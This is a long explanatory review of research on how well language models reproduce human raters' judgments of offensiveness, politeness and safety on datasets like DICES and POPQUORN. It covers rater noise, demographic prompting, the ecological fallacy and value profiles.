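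The early simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, as if new people judged every item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They compared two simulations based on DICES-350, one in which the same raters judged every item and one that drew new raters for each item. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 with the same raters and 0.019 with new ones, so ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was. For the average error in predicted shares, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

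The effect was larger for a dataset of toxic comments that raters had judged in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch's raters together, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The variance formula predicts both results, since repeated answers from one person contain less new information than answers from new people.

None of these recommendations is about demographic groups, which the 2026 paper leaves to future work. If they also apply to groups, "more than ten raters per item" would have to mean more than ten from the group being measured. DICES-350 meets that standard for each of its five racial categories, though only narrowly for its 13 multiracial raters. In POPQUORN, hardly any comments have more than ten Black raters.

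Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for their test. In their simulations, a model that was better than the human raters passed 88% of the time with that many items. But a claim about Latinx people in general would need more Latinx raters.

### Asking the same person twice

The study of rater consistency mentioned earlier also found that raters changed their answers about 25% of the time, which limits how well any model can predict individuals. Suppose a rater gives their usual answer to each yes-or-no question 85% of the time. Two answers to the same question will then agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), as in the study. The best possible model would always predict the usual answer and be right 85% of the time. A model that gave the usual answer only 85% of the time, as the rater does, would be right about 75% of the time.

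The limit is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in hard cases. If the rater is completely consistent on half of the questions and effectively tosses a coin on the rest, the best any model can do is 75%.

DICES-350 has one answer per rater for each conversation, so an analyst can't separate a rater's lasting reaction to a conversation from a passing one. This matters less for group averages, because passing reactions are part of the residual, and their effect on the average shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

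Models' ratings are much more consistent. When Movva and colleagues ran the same prompt twice on 330 conversations from DICES-990, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.94 or higher for each model they checked. Repeating a prompt therefore does little to improve the comparison.

### Public answers in training data

DICES and POPQUORN have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen the ratings during training. A model that had memorized the share of "unsafe" answers for each conversation would score well on DICES even if it couldn't judge a new conversation. POPQUORN's comments and their original Ruddit scores, which date from 2021, have been public for longer.

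Leakage could also distort comparisons between groups. Most POPQUORN raters are White, so its overall averages mainly reflect White raters' answers. A model that had memorized those averages would seem to match White people's views. A developer could check for this by collecting ratings of new comments from similar people and seeing whether the model's scores fall.

Developers can leak answers in a milder way by using the test data to choose a prompt. Movva and colleagues avoided this by choosing their prompt wording on DICES-990 and keeping DICES-350 for the final comparison. Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods, which gave every model several chances to pass the test on the same conversations.

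## Which groups' ratings language models match

A model's default perspective is the group whose ratings it matches best when its prompt names no group. Most studies of it use POPQUORN, and most report that models match White raters better than Black raters. The gap is probably real, but smaller than some published figures. Demographic prompting does not reliably close the gap, and for offensiveness ratings it often makes the match with Black raters worse.

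### Distance from a group's average, or from each person

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, had nine models rate POPQUORN's comments and emails from 1 to 5. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and seven models whose weights anyone can download, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each item, the researchers measured the distance between the model's rating and a group's average rating, then used a regression to compare these distances between groups.

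On politeness, all nine models' ratings were further from those of Black raters (by 0.07 to 0.27 points) and Asian raters (by 0.11 to 0.21) than from those of White raters. The paper reports the same pattern for offensiveness, but its detailed results are more mixed. GPT-3.5 was further from Black raters than from White raters by 0.32 points, and GPT-4 by 0.22. Mistral and Qwen showed no significant difference, and Tulu2-7B was slightly closer to Black raters.

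As in the Ruddit comparison, noise could explain a large part of these gaps, because a typical comment has about six White raters and only one or two Black raters, if any. Suppose that White and Black raters see a comment in exactly the same way, and that each of them is equally likely to rate it 1, 2 or 3. A model that answers 2 is exactly right for both groups. On average it will still be 0.67 points away from a single rating, but only 0.26 points away from the average of six. That difference of 0.40 points is larger than any gap in the study. (The effect is weaker for less accurate models, so it does not show that the gaps are all noise.)

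In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual ratings, three for each item. Each distance is therefore measured to one person's answer, however many raters the group has. Their regression also includes a term for each rater's personal leaning.

With this method, neither model was significantly further from Asian raters than from White ones, which suggests that noise produced much of the Asian gap that Sun and colleagues found. GPT-4o was still further from Black raters than from White ones, by 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14 on politeness. For Claude, the gaps were 0.19 and 0.15. Schäfer and colleagues call these effects small, and raters' demographics explained little of the variation in distance.

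A difference in answer options may have widened the gap. POPQUORN's raters used a scale that ended at "very offensive", while the models chose from five labels that ended at "extremely offensive". If a rater and a model both chose "very offensive", the rater's answer counted as 5 and the model's as 4. Black raters gave higher scores on both tasks, so this mismatch probably affected them more than other groups.

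Gender made little difference in either study. Five of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested gave politeness ratings significantly closer to women's than to men's, but the difference was less than 0.07 points.

### The default in 23 open-weight models

Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers using the score s, on which 1 is a perfect match. Their data were 43,402 ratings from POPQUORN's two rating tasks and a set of tweets rated for intimacy. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Eleven are base models, trained only to continue text. The other 12 are instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to respond to requests.

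When the prompt named no group, the average s was 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters among base models, and 0.047 higher among instruction-tuned ones. To match Black raters as well as White ones, a base model would have to move about 36% of its probability one step along the scale, and an instruction-tuned model about 19% (the differences in s multiplied by 4, the largest possible distance on a five-point scale). Both kinds of model matched people with a college degree best, and men and women about equally well.

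However, the groups that models match best vary by task. On offensiveness, the White–Black gap for instruction-tuned models was only 0.023, and three of the 12 did not match White raters better than Black ones. Nine of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less on offensiveness, while all 12 were closest to college graduates on politeness. "White and college-educated" therefore describes an average over three tasks and may not hold for any one of them.

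Occhipinti and colleagues checked whether the number of raters explained the gaps. They kept one random rating per group for each item, recalculated the scores, and repeated this 20 times. Most of the gaps for base models shrank sharply and a few reversed. The gaps for instruction-tuned models shrank too, but all of these models still matched White raters better than Black and Asian raters. The researchers therefore trust the order of the racial groups for instruction-tuned models but not the size of the gaps, so 0.047 is not a good estimate of how much worse these models match Black raters.

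Because s favors spread-out predictions, it gives base models an advantage. On a scale from 0 (all probability on one answer) to 1 (an even split), base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27. As a second check, the researchers repeated the comparison with mode accuracy, which uses only the top answer from the model and from the group. Most of the racial gaps for instruction-tuned models grew.

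But mode accuracy favours groups with more raters. Suppose 60% of each group would rate a comment 1 and 40% would rate it 2. A model that answers 1 will match a single rater 60% of the time, but it will match the most common answer among six raters 82% of the time if ties count as matches. The larger gaps under mode accuracy may therefore reflect the number of raters again, so the check with one rating per group is better evidence.

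Even that check has limits. If Black raters disagree with one another more than White raters do, any model will score lower with them. All 12 models were also compared with the same Black raters, about 34 people on the offensiveness task, so the agreement among the models is much weaker evidence than 12 independent studies would be.

### Newer models and older raters

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested more recent models on POPQUORN, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concentrated on age. When the prompt named no group, GPT-5.2's estimate of how offensive people found the comments was off by 14 percentage points for raters aged 18 to 34, 18 points for those aged 35 to 49, and 28 points for those 50 or over. Its errors on politeness were 4, 7 and 11 points for the same age groups.

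Other studies also found that models' ratings tended to be closer to those of younger raters. Schäfer and colleagues found that GPT-4o's and Claude's offensiveness ratings differed from a rater's by about 0.01 points more for each year of the rater's age, or roughly 0.4 points more for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old. Most of the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to the youngest raters, although the best-matched age group varied by task.

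The result for GPT-5.2 adds less evidence than it appears to, because the sample is unusual. Mehrotra and colleagues used 1,000 ratings from each task. People aged 50 or over supplied about 11% of the offensiveness ratings and 5% of the politeness ratings, compared with 37% and 44% in the larger samples that Schäfer and colleagues drew from the same dataset. The politeness sample also appears to contain no Asian raters. A random draw of 1,000 ratings would almost never produce such a sample. The ratings may instead have come from a few dozen people or fewer, with up to 50 from each. If so, as few as two or three people aged 50 or over could have supplied that group's offensiveness ratings.

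The evidence for a White default is also weaker outside POPQUORN. Mehrotra and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on three datasets about irony, sarcasm and hate speech. None of their 21 tests found a significant difference in error rate between groups after correction for the number of tests. The largest gap was on sarcasm, where the error rate with one version of the prompt was 38% for Black raters and 23% to 30% for other ethnic groups. With only 1,000 ratings per dataset, the tests could have missed real differences of a few percentage points.

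Two studies using DICES-350 also found no clear gap for Black raters, though neither could rule out a small one. Movva and colleagues tested GPT-4, and Omar and colleagues tested the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Adding a group to the prompt

Demographic prompting is supposed to correct a default by telling the model whose judgment to give. Sun and colleagues tried prompts such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" and measured whether the model's ratings moved closer to that group's. This is how many of their nine models changed significantly on offensiveness:

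| Group in the prompt | Closer to the group | No clear change | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Asian | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Men | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Women | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The prompt improved the match most consistently for White raters, whom most of the models already matched best. The largest changes for Black raters made the match worse, with Mistral moving 0.31 points further from their ratings and Qwen 0.27.

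GPT-3.5's ratings moved 0.18 points closer to those of Black raters when the prompt mentioned a Black person, but it gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group. The improvement is therefore based only on the remaining 29% of comments. GPT-4 never refused, and naming Black raters did not significantly change its error.

A model's answer can also change because the prompt is longer. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with placebo profiles, which gave the rater's height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour. Demographic profiles changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.19 points on average and Claude's by 0.16. The placebos changed ratings by about as much, and sometimes more. The researchers argue that demographic profiles still have a more systematic effect, because the changes varied with the attribute in a way the placebo changes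 did not. Even so, a changed answer is poor evidence that a model has taken a group's views into account.

*Whose View of Safety?* reports a more favourable result for AI-generated images. A small Gemma model's safety ratings had a correlation of 0.024 with intersectional groups' ratings when the prompt contained no demographic details, and 0.23 when it did. The paper calls the improvement small and inconsistent. The 0.23 figure averages prompts with and without example ratings, so the examples may have contributed. The model was also close to useless without demographic details, so anything that helped it do the task at all would have raised its correlation with every group.

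Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic prompting improved the match for ten of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged, so the average hardly changed. For these models, the effect on offensiveness ratings varied widely by group, and naming the group lowered s by 0.035 for women, 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about 35% of the model's probability one step further from Black women's answers. For Black raters, s fell by only 0.018 on intimacy, and no minority group's match fell on politeness.

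Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones matched raters better overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between size and match. Across all 23 models, however, size had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much naming a group in the prompt helped.

### Exaggerated differences and a high starting point

Ideally, telling a model to answer as a member of a group would shift its average rating by as much as that group's average differs from the average of all raters. Occhipinti and colleagues compared these two differences on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 is one point on the original five-point scale. Black raters' average for offensiveness was 0.052 above the average of all raters, but telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the overall average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their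 ratings by 0.039. The researchers conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype, which exaggerates real differences and adds false ones.

Exaggeration alone cannot explain why the match got worse. If a model's average had started at the average for all raters, it would have been 0.052 below Black raters' average. Raising it by 0.080 would have left it 0.028 above Black raters' average, which is closer.

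The models' starting point matters more. Instruction-tuned models tended to overrate offensiveness even when the prompt named no group, so raising their ratings took them further from every group. Suppose a model's average rating is 0.40, while the average is 0.22 for all raters and 0.27 for Black raters. Raising the model's ratings by 0.08 increases its error for Black raters from 0.13 to 0.21. Even raising them by 0.05, the exact difference between Black raters and all raters, would increase the error to 0.18.

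The results fit this account. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the match fell (a correlation of −0.93). Politeness showed the opposite pattern because the models' ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Raising them usually improved the match, even though only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. Base models also overrated offensiveness, but most profiles lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to people's.

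Mehrotra and colleagues' results suggest that much of the error in newer models is also common to all groups. Giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a few randomly chosen examples of people's ratings cut its average error on offensiveness from 28.9 to 5.3 percentage points, although the prompt named no group. Describing the rater's demographics instead raised the error to 48.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the same pattern, with an error of 37.7 points for a plain prompt, 6.0 with examples and 41.4 with demographics. Of the eight models, six had larger errors when given demographics, and all but Claude Opus 4.6 had smaller errors when given examples.

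Group contrasts remove any error that is the same for every group. Subtracting the shift for one profile from the shift for another in Occhipinti and colleagues' results gives the instruction-tuned models' contrasts, here in points on the five-point scale:

| Task | Contrast | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.28 | +0.42 |
| Offensiveness | Asian minus White | +0.06 | +0.14 |
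| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.12 | −0.19 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| Intimacy | Asian minus White | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | +0.12 | +0.06 |

The models exaggerated all three contrasts on offensiveness but did not do so consistently on the other tasks. They came close to the Black–White contrast on intimacy and the Asian–White contrast on politeness. They got the direction of two other racial contrasts wrong. On politeness, for example, Black raters gave higher scores than White raters, but the models gave lower scores when they answered as a Black person than as a White person.

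The differences between groups of human raters are also uncertain. If a tenth of the variation within comments comes from raters' personal leanings, the Black–White difference of 0.28 points on offensiveness has a margin of error of about 0.13 points. The models' difference of 0.42 is at the edge of that range, so sampling error could explain most of the apparent 50% exaggeration. The evidence about gender is firmer because POPQUORN has many more women than Black raters. The margin of error for gender is about 0.09 points, and the models' difference is 0.18 points too high.

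### Checks on the harm to Black raters

Noise in the human ratings is less of a problem when estimating a prompt's effect than when estimating the model's default perspective, because the predictions with and without the prompt are compared with the same ratings. When Occhipinti and colleagues resampled both the models and the ratings, the fall of 0.087 for Black women had a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.132. But they resampled the ratings within each comment, so the interval does not account for how a different set of Black women might have answered. Where a comment had only one rating from a Black woman, resampling returned the same rating every time. If half of the 34 or so Black raters on this task are women, the finding depends on about 17 people.

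The researchers also checked whether the base models had improved because their predictions were spread out. Under mode accuracy, the base models' average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032, so the prompts did make their most probable answers more accurate. The average effect on instruction-tuned models stayed near zero.

Another objection is that the study took the models' ratings from the probabilities of the five answer letters, without comparing them with answers the models wrote out in full. Those letters received at least 96.7% of the probability in every base model and 99.7% in every instruction-tuned one, so other responses were unlikely. But a model that reasons before answering, or that can refuse as GPT-3.5 did, might give different ratings.

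Demographic prompting also worsened the match with Black raters when the test was repeated as an interview, in which the model's side of the conversation stated the profile in the first person ("I am White"). The drop was slightly larger than with the original prompt. But in the interview version, instruction-tuned models on average matched all 16 groups less well, including White people and men, whose match had improved with the original prompt. The claim that demographic prompting improves the match with majority groups is therefore less secure than the claim that it worsens the match with Black raters.

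### Longer profiles

Describing a rater in more detail in the prompt might improve the model's predictions. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the attributes in five datasets, including both of POPQUORN's rating tasks. It used five open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. For the rating tasks, it measured agreement using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

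When adding rater attributes to the prompt improved agreement, agreement usually peaked with one to three attributes, and the full set was never best. On a dataset of toxic comments, Mistral's kappa rose from 0.28 with no profile to 0.32 when the prompt gave the rater's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. The best number of attributes sometimes exceeded three, as with DeepSeek, which did best on sentiment with five.

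On POPQUORN, four of the five models had their highest agreement on politeness when the prompt contained no demographics, and adding race lowered DeepSeek's kappa from 0.24 to 0.10. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that improved any model's agreement. It raised Qwen's kappa from 0.21 to 0.26, but three of the five models did not improve with any combination of attributes.

The peak is partly due to the researchers reporting the best score for each number of attributes. With eight attributes, as in the toxicity dataset, there are 56 ways to choose three and only one way to choose all eight. The best of 56 scores would usually beat a single score even if the attributes made no difference. This can't fully explain the peak, because there are 70 ways to choose four attributes and most of the peaks came earlier. But the researchers chose and scored the best combinations on the same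 ratings, so a developer who copied one of them should expect a smaller gain on new data.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that naming an attribute in the prompt helps when its subgroups react to the same words. They trained a simple word-based classifier on the human ratings and found that different words tended to signal offensiveness for men and for women (the correlation between their weights was −0.32). They argue that no single prompt can satisfy both groups, but each of their gender prompts named only one gender and so had to satisfy only that group. If men and women do react to different words, naming the rater's gender would be more useful to a model that had learned this difference. The low agreement could mean that these small models have not learned it.

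## Whether demographic groups predict individual ratings

A prompt that tells a model to answer as a Black woman is useful only if Black women rate comments in similar ways. Groups' average ratings differ in DICES and POPQUORN, but we may learn little about any one member from a difference between averages. Inferring a person's views from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to raters, citing a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson. In its example, White raters are more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but this may not be true of an individual White rater.

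### Two groups that mostly overlap

In an invented example, rural raters call 50% of a set of comments offensive on average, and city raters 40%. Individuals vary around their group's average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 raters in each group, the 10-point gap would be about 3.5 times its standard error, so it would almost certainly be real. It would still be a poor guide to individuals:

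| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the two bell curves | 80% |
| City raters who are stricter than the average rural rater | 31% |
| Chance that a random rural rater is stricter than a random city rater | 64% |
| Share of the variance between people that the group explains | 6% |

The last row compares the variance of the group averages with the total variance. Each average lies 5 points from the overall average of 45 (if the groups are equally large), so:

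share explained = 5² / (5² + 20²) = 25 / 425 = 0.06

Someone who guessed 45% for every rater would typically miss by 20.6 points. Guessing each rater's group average instead would reduce the error only to 20 points.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted multilevel models to eight datasets of safety ratings, including DICES-990. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity significantly improved the fit in six of the eight, but reduced the variance between raters' personal leanings by only 5.25% on average.

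Groups explain even less about single answers, which also depend on how a person reacts to the particular item and on accidental errors. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* measured how much of the disagreement about the same item each demographic attribute explains. No attribute explained more than 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. Raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups.

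### Training a model on raters' backgrounds

Demographic prompting might work badly because models have never learned how groups differ. If so, training them on real ratings should help. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* using DEMO, a collection of five existing datasets that record each rater's age, gender, race and education.

| Task | Items | Raters | Ratings |
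|---|---|---|---|
| How intimate a tweet is | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| How offensive a comment is (POPQUORN) | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| How polite an email is (POPQUORN) | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe (DICES-350) | 350 | 104 | 36,050 |
| How positive or negative a tweet is | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

The researchers count 2,614 raters and 147,297 ratings in DEMO. This excludes the 19 DICES raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work. But the researchers' breakdown of the training and test data lists all 123 DICES raters, so the experiments probably included those 19.

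They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict a particular person's answer to a particular item. One version received only the text. Another also received the rater's four attributes, in a line such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". A third received the text and an identifying number for the rater, and a fourth received the text, the number and the attributes.

The researchers scored the predictions with macro-averaged F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model was right when it predicted that answer with the share of the real cases it found. The macro average weights every answer equally, so a model that always predicts the most common answer scores badly.

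They also divided the data in two ways. In a split by item, the test uses new items but familiar raters. For offensiveness, the model trained on 1,050 comments and faced 300 others in the test, while all 262 raters appeared in both parts. The model had therefore seen about 35 answers from each person. In a split by rater, the test uses new people. The model trained on the answers of 183 raters, and the test covered 53 others, though many of the comments were the same. (The researchers used the remaining comments or raters to choose training settings.)

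| Added to the text | Split by item | Split by rater |
|---|---|---|
| Four attributes | Small gain on every task | Almost no gain |
| Identifying number | Much larger gain | Almost no gain |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Almost no gain |

An ID number can't help predict a new rater's answers, because the training data has no answers linked to it. Demographic attributes could have helped, since the training data included other women, other Black raters and other people in their forties. If the model had learned how such people tend to rate, some of the gain should have carried over to new raters.

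### Attributes that identify one person

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographic attributes to recognise individuals. Only one rater in POPQUORN's offensiveness task is an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, so that description identifies him. A model given the description with 35 of his answers can learn his rating habits.

Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data with raters who had the most common combinations. When the data was split by item, adding attributes produced large gains for raters with unique combinations but no consistent or substantial gain for those with common ones. They conclude that the model learned almost nothing about how demographics relate to ratings.

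The comparison has a weakness on the POPQUORN tasks, because the five most common combinations of attributes for offensiveness all describe White people aged 50 or over. A model that sees only the text is already trained mainly on White raters' answers, so adding the information that a rater is White can improve its predictions less. The common combinations in DICES-350 are more varied, with Asian millennial men and White Generation Z women (all with college degrees) tied as the most common, and attributes didn't clearly help there either.

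The researchers acknowledge that people with rare demographic combinations might also have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings. Splitting the data by rater can't rule this out, because if only one person has a combination, a model tested on that person hasn't trained on anyone who shares it. The test groups were small too. At POPQUORN's rates, about seven of the 53 offensiveness raters would be Black. The researchers trained each version 30 times, but if the test raters stayed the same, the repetitions measure how much the results vary between training runs, not how much they would change with another 53 people.

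*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* reached a similar conclusion earlier, using 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people. Its basic model had a separate output for each rater. The researchers added a layer for each demographic group and, for comparison, repeated this with raters assigned to groups at random. For women, the macro-averaged F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. No difference for any group was statistically significant. But the basic model already used each person's past answers, so the experiment shows only that group membership added nothing beyond those answers. Group membership might still help predict the ratings of someone who hasn't rated anything.

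### Benchmarks that reuse the same raters

Like the Learning with Disagreements competition, a benchmark that splits only by item can't test predictions for new people, however many new items it contains. A developer testing a simulated rater should also hold out raters, and ideally test on new items rated by new people. Every rater is new to a model that wasn't deliberately trained on the dataset, unless the public ratings leaked into its training data.

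Many studies that report gains from demographics split their data only by item. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that single attributes are too crude and that rich combinations work better. They trained models on combinations that included education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.73 on hate speech and 0.65 on toxicity, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for a model that had a separate output for each rater but no demographics.

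Zhang and Çöltekin kept the test texts separate from the training texts but not the raters. Judging by their counts, nearly all of the hate speech raters in the test, and about two-thirds of the toxicity raters, had also supplied training data. The more attributes a profile contains, the fewer people share it, so richer combinations would also improve predictions if the model were only recognising individuals. Zhang and Çöltekin may be right about combinations, but a much better test would use raters who had supplied no training data.

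The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) sends each rating task to different parts of the network depending partly on the rater's demographics. It also learns a separate representation of each rater. The overlap between training and test raters was 92% for POPQUORN's offensiveness task and 85% for DICES-350. It was only 40% on a large toxicity dataset, where the model beat every competitor in every demographic group. That result is harder to explain by the model recognising individual raters, although the scores combine raters seen in training with new ones.

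### Jury learning and survey answers

Some earlier work found group information more useful. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a developer choose whose judgments a toxicity classifier should follow. The developer might ask for a jury of six men and six women, divided equally among four racial groups. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median result. Juries chosen by 16 online moderators reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions.

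The system predicts each rater's answer, rather than one answer per group, to avoid the ecological fallacy. A developer can see how much the Black jurors disagree with one another and how the verdict changes when other Black raters replace them. But every juror simulates someone in the dataset, so the system can't include kinds of people the dataset left out.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used the same toxicity ratings in *When the Majority is Wrong*, with some additional survey questions, including whether raters had seen toxic comments and whether they considered such comments a problem. The table gives each system's average error in predicting a person's rating, in points on a 0-to-4 scale.

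| Information about the rater | Gordon and colleagues | *When the Majority is Wrong* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Identifying number | – | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Demographics and identifying number | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | – | 0.69 |

Adding raters' demographics reduced the prediction error by 0.09 in both studies. In Gordon and colleagues' study, identifying the individual rater reduced it by another 0.20. In the other study, adding the rater's identifying number made predictions worse, perhaps because the system received the number as ordinary text. A language model has learned what the word "conservative" suggests about a person, but not what an arbitrary number does.

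Both studies tested predictions on new comments, but most of the raters were also in the training data, so the gains from demographics may again come partly from identifying individual raters. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers matched more than one person.

Recognising individual raters is unlikely to explain one of the paper's results, however. A model that received only each rater's race, which social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem had an error of 0.79, as low as the model with full demographics. Each combination of these facts had 31 raters on average, with a standard deviation of 142, which implies that a typical rater shared theirs with several hundred others.

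The gain of 0.09 may be partly luck. Adding only gender raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, although a useless fact should have left it about the same, so training itself may shift the error by more than the gain. Also, one of the three useful facts was an attitude to toxic posts, which is much closer to the rating task than race or age is.

### Describing people by how they rate

If demographics describe raters poorly, a few of a person's own ratings may describe them better. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn some of each person's ratings into a short written description, called a value profile. A profile might mention a "High tolerance for offensive language" or a "Narrow definition of toxicity". A smaller model then used the profile to predict that person's other ratings.

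The researchers trained the smaller model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They measured how useful a description was by how much it raised the probabilities that the model gave to people's actual answers. Example ratings helped most, and value profiles kept more than 70% of that benefit on each of the four large datasets. Demographics generally produced a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant, except on a survey of political opinions, where the demographics included political affiliation.

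On DICES-990, sorting raters into two profile types kept 60% of the benefit of example ratings. One type tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to possible harm. These types predicted ratings better than country did. With four types, each demographic group was spread almost evenly across them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also sorts raters by behaviour, grouping those who tend to agree, and reports better predictions than from majority labels or from separate models for each rater.

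Value profiles can predict a new rater's answers only if that rater has already rated some items. Every test rater supplied at least two ratings for the profile, and the DICES raters usually supplied many more. The method therefore extends a person's existing answers to more items. The profiles may also reflect something other than values, because a rater who readily answers "Yes" to DICES's many safety questions would look sensitive to harm, whatever their moral views.

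### Small effects on people, large effects on averages

Weak prediction of individuals doesn't make group differences unreal or unimportant. Take an item that splits all raters evenly, and an attribute that divides them into two groups of equal size. The gap between the groups' shares of "offensive" answers is then:

gap = √(share of variance explained)

The most that any attribute explains in DICES is 1.7% of the disagreement. That would correspond to a gap of 13 points, with 56.5% of one group and 43.5% of the other objecting. Guessing a person's answer from their group would be right only 56.5% of the time. But if each group had 100,000 members, 13,000 more people would object in one than in the other, which could reasonably matter to a company deciding whether to publish the item.

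*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* explains why tests on individuals can miss such effects. Demographics can leave a variance of up to 0.25 unexplained in one person's yes-or-no answer, enough to hide an improvement of 0.01 in a model's squared error. Averaging over raters reduces this variance, just as it reduces the sampling error in a group's share. With 25 raters, the variance falls to 0.01, and the same improvement becomes detectable.

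Their experiments seem to show this. Across nine prompted models and three datasets, adding demographics left the accuracy of individual predictions at about 59%. But the squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for group averages and from 0.191 to 0.132 for the average of all raters.

Adding profiles may also produce these gains simply by making the model's answers vary. Without demographics, a model gives the same answer for every rater of an item, so its predicted share of "yes" answers is always 0% or 100%. Suppose that 40% of raters find a comment offensive and the model answers "no" for all of them. Its squared error is 0.16. If adding profiles changed 30% of the answers to "yes" at random, the error would fall to 0.01, even though the changes were unrelated to any group. Shuffling the profiles among raters, as in the 2023 toxicity experiment, would show how much of the gain came from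 variety alone.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. The researchers asked models to explain their reasoning and then say whether a rater's group would find a post more or less offensive than people in general. The answers gave some indication of which groups were stricter overall. The models were much less successful at predicting which posts a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently. Prompted models beat chance at predicting the direction by less than four percentage points, and trained models did not clearly beat chance.

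## Model estimates compared with small human panels

A developer can ask a model what percentage of women would call a comment toxic, instead of telling it to answer as a woman. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues argue that models answer such questions well, and that one model estimate can be about as accurate as the answers of three to five women. Their result is about single comments. When Mehrotra and colleagues estimated each group's average over many comments, the models' ratings were often far off until the researchers corrected them with a sample of human ratings.

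### Estimating a group's answer instead of giving one

Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. A model that perfectly imitated a randomly chosen woman would answer "toxic" 70% of the time. If each answer is treated as an estimate of the percentage of women who find the comment toxic, it counts as either 100% or 0%. The average squared error is then 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), the same as for one real woman's answer. A model that answers "60%" has a squared error of only 0.01. It could achieve this without having more information about women than the first model, because a percentage can reflect disagreement among them in a way that a single verdict can't.

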